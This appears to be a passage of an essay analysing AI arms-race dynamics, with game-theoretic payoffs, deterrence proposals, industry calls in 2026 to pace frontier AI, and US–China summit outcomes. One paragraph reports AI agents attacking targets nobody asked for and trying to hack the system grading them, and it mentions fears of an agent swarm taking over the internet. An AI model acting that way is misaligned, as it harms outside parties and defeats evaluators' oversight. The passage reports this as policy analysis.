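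This is true only in a narrow sense. Racing and restraint are now both worth 3 against a rival that holds back, but racing is still better against a rival that races, so a government with the slightest doubt about its rival would race. For restraint to be fully stable, racing while the rival holds back must be worth less than mutual restraint.

A shared catastrophe can make it so. Keep the original payoffs, but suppose that a catastrophe, whoever caused it, would leave each side with −6 instead. Suppose also that its probability is zero if both hold back, 20% if one side races and 30% if both do. Your expected payoffs are then:

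| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 3 | −1.2 |
| **You race** | 2 | −0.4 |

Now, if you are sure what your rival will do, your best choice is to do the same. Racing while it holds back would give you a one-in-five chance of disaster in return for a prize you value only slightly more than peace. If you are unsure, then with these numbers holding back is better when you think your rival is at least 44% likely to hold back.

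Either of two changes in the risks would remove this dependence on trust. If both risks were less than half as high, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the prisoner's dilemma would return. If the risk from a lone racer stayed at 20% but two racers caused a catastrophe more than 40% of the time, restraint would be better even against a racing rival, because the added danger of joining in would outweigh the benefit.

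Belief matters most between these extremes. With payoffs like those in the table, a government that constantly hears its rival is racing may become less than 44% confident that the rival will hold back, and start racing itself, even if neither side wanted a race. In a true prisoner's dilemma, both sides would race whatever they heard. Belief in a race can therefore be self-fulfilling only if the danger is serious enough that two rivals who trusted each other would hold back.

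Katja Grace, an AI researcher, described a similar situation in a 2023 Time essay, "AI is not an arms race". Grace imagined a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all get across by walking carefully, but someone might sprint for fear that somebody else will, and break the ice under everyone. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes the same danger but reaches a gloomier conclusion. It places Washington and Beijing in a "suicide region", where both know that the technology is unsafe but are even more afraid that the other will get it first. This corresponds to the right-hand column of the table, where each side already expects the other to race.

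### How much a winner would gain

Much of the case for racing depends on the value of winning alone, which Arbel and Tokson think is small because there is no finish line. To win permanently, a country would have to conquer its rival, destroy its ability to do AI research and keep watch over it, or threaten it with annihilation. They think politicians who want this should say so openly. They concede that some technological leads last for decades, such as those in advanced chipmaking machines and stealth aircraft. But those leads depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down, whereas AI methods spread through papers, products and staff who change jobs.

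Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a rival about to lose everything would try to stop the leader. It could sabotage the leader's data centres or steal its model, since AI companies can't yet keep out the most capable state hackers. An intelligence explosion might put the leader ahead too quickly for the rival to act, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own AI, in which case nobody would win.

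States have sometimes attacked a rival to stop it from gaining a decisive advantage. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that a nuclear power would do so now, partly because most leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction. Their disbelief is dangerous because they may also ignore the risk of losing control of AI. But it also means that anyone who persuades governments that a decisive race is on may give them a reason to attack. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would be an obvious flashpoint.

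Those who favour racing also argue that AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, and that each year of delay would postpone these benefits. They add that safety researchers may need the most capable models, both to study and to use in their work, so slowing AI down could slow safety research too.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that much safety research is useful only to someone who can stop, because there is little point in finding out that a model is dangerous if competition forces you to release it anyway. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers also get half as long with each generation of models. Other protections, such as legislation, treaties and public debate, don't involve models and don't speed up just because AI development does.

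### Whether a rival will race anyway

The most common defence of racing is that none of this matters if the other side won't stop. Goertzel and Pitt made this argument in 2012, and they were right to raise it, because holding back alone is the worst outcome in the table above.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think no country can be certain that its rival will race no matter what, and they don't say what a country with that certainty should do. They argue that a country that holds back makes its rival less afraid of being dominated, and so substantially less likely to race. But they give no case of a state that slowed its AI work because another had done so. The other side has no such evidence either. The missile build-up after Khrushchev's boasts shows that a false belief about a rival can speed a country up, but it is little evidence of how rivals respond to restraint.

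Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in 2025 that states deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too close to it, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks, and with missiles as a last resort. Two of the three had earlier warned Washington about losing to China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the idea deserves study because it might gain time, but they doubt that it would last. Better algorithms will eventually let people train powerful models without giant data centres that an enemy can find, and a government that wrongly believed its rival was training such a model might start a war. The scheme also prevents a race only if all the main players already expect the others to carry out the threat.

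They put more weight on agreements that each side can check. Inspection would raise a country's confidence that its rival was holding back, and penalties would make racing alone less attractive. If the penalties were large enough, countries would hardly need to trust each other. But they admit there are few concrete ideas for penalties strong enough to deter a government that thinks world domination is within reach.

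### The calls to slow down in 2026

If fear of a rival can start a race, a credible promise of restraint might help stop one. Several people tried this in 2026.

In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to support international tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The signers worked at nearly a dozen firms, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to EMARKETER's *Americans doubt US AI leadership as China gains an edge in perception*. The letter showed that many people who work on AI wanted its development to slow down, but employees can't commit their companies to slowing it.

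In September, Anthropic's chief executive took a partial step toward reversing the race. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that Anthropic and its competitors must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet.

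The essay proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- **Inspection.** Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
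- **Coordination with rivals.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Amodei also explained why slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when others first called for a pause. He said the models of that time were too weak to reveal much about dangerous AI, and that studying them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. By 2026, he argued, models could deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so another year or two of study would be very valuable. He thus accepts the claim that safety research needs advanced models, but uses it as a reason to slow down now that such models exist.

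Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed the September call, Axios reports. They had spent a decade trying to get ahead of one another, yet they publicly agreed on the need to slow down. Their endorsement did not commit any of their companies to a slower pace.

In November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Amodei still rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

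OpenAI made a different proposal on 30 November. According to The Next Web, Altman and Brockman suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. OpenAI suggested measuring a model's ability by how well it predicts text.

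Four days later, Kaplan replied for Anthropic. He published the company's own figures on that measure and offered to work together, but objected that the measure leaves out much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A company could stay under the limit in pretraining and make its model far more capable in later stages, so both companies could keep the agreement and still race. An agreement to slow down is of little use until its members know what their measure captures.

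### What the companies have bound themselves to

Anthropic's clearest commitment is to the first of Amodei's three steps. It has begun working with embedded evaluators, but it can still withhold much of what they find from the public. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had also taken first steps toward following the rest of the framework voluntarily, "steps which we hope to formalize over time". He added that the company would stop if it believed that AI could not be built safely. Like OpenAI's old promise to stand aside for a safer project, this promise lets the company judge when its condition is met.

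OpenAI's limits would depend on an agreement with other laboratories. This condition is reasonable if each company would hold back only when it expected the others to, and based on Fudenberg and Koh's model, inspection could make that expectation credible. But a company that expects no agreement gives up little by making such an offer.

Amodei's answer to this problem is a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practice puts pressure on the others. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. This pressure could plausibly spread a practice like publishing a risk report, which takes little effort and appeals to recruits, but it is less likely to make companies go slowly, which could lose them customers. Amodei also admits that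 Anthropic has more influence when it leads, but that leading speeds up the whole field.

### Objections to pacing

David Sacks, now an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The suspicion is that large companies want rules that smaller ones can't afford to follow. This objection is somewhat persuasive against risk assessments and resident inspectors, which would burden small companies most if the law applied to them. It is much less persuasive against a speed limit at the frontier, which would mainly restrict Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Lawmakers could address much of the objection by exempting companies that are well behind.

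Others object that slowing down is too risky for the United States. Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insists that the country will stay ahead of China. Amodei says that America could keep its lead under coordinated pacing, but that depends on what Chinese companies do. If American laboratories were six months ahead and worked at half speed for a year while Chinese ones carried on as before, the lead would disappear, because the Americans would make six months' progress and the Chinese would make twelve.

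In practice the lead would probably shrink more slowly, because followers that learn from the leader's models have less to learn when the leader slows down. American officials who say that Chinese companies depend heavily on copying therefore have a weaker case against slowing down than they may realise. Slowing down would endanger the lead more if Chinese progress is mostly independent.

Amodei's other protection is to keep the controls on chip exports while seeking Beijing's cooperation on safety. Chinese officials could easily see this as containment, since the United States would be asking China to accept limits on AI while restricting its access to the hardware it needs to catch up. Washington could reply that an agreed pace is harder to sustain between equals than when one country is clearly ahead, because a clear leader has time to be careful. But Chinese officials would have to accept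 second place to find that persuasive.

The plan may also be too slow to prevent the danger it describes. In September, Amodei feared a catastrophe within six to twelve months. By the end of November, two of those months had passed, and the proposed speed limit was still an outline for a law.

### The talks between Trump and Xi

Trump and Xi met in Washington in September and agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. The White House said the two leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence".

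Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into what it meant. On the same day, he told other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Later that month, the American government said both men believed humans should always be involved in major military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side had explained how this would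 work.

These agreements could make an accident or a misunderstanding less likely to end in war, one of the dangers Rendall and colleagues describe. They don't limit how fast either country develops AI or give either a way to check what the other is building. A government that suspected its rival of racing before the summits would have little reason to change its mind afterwards.

Beijing might even have become more suspicious, because the United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. Beijing knows immediately when it loses access to chips, but it can't tell whether an American laboratory has slowed down.
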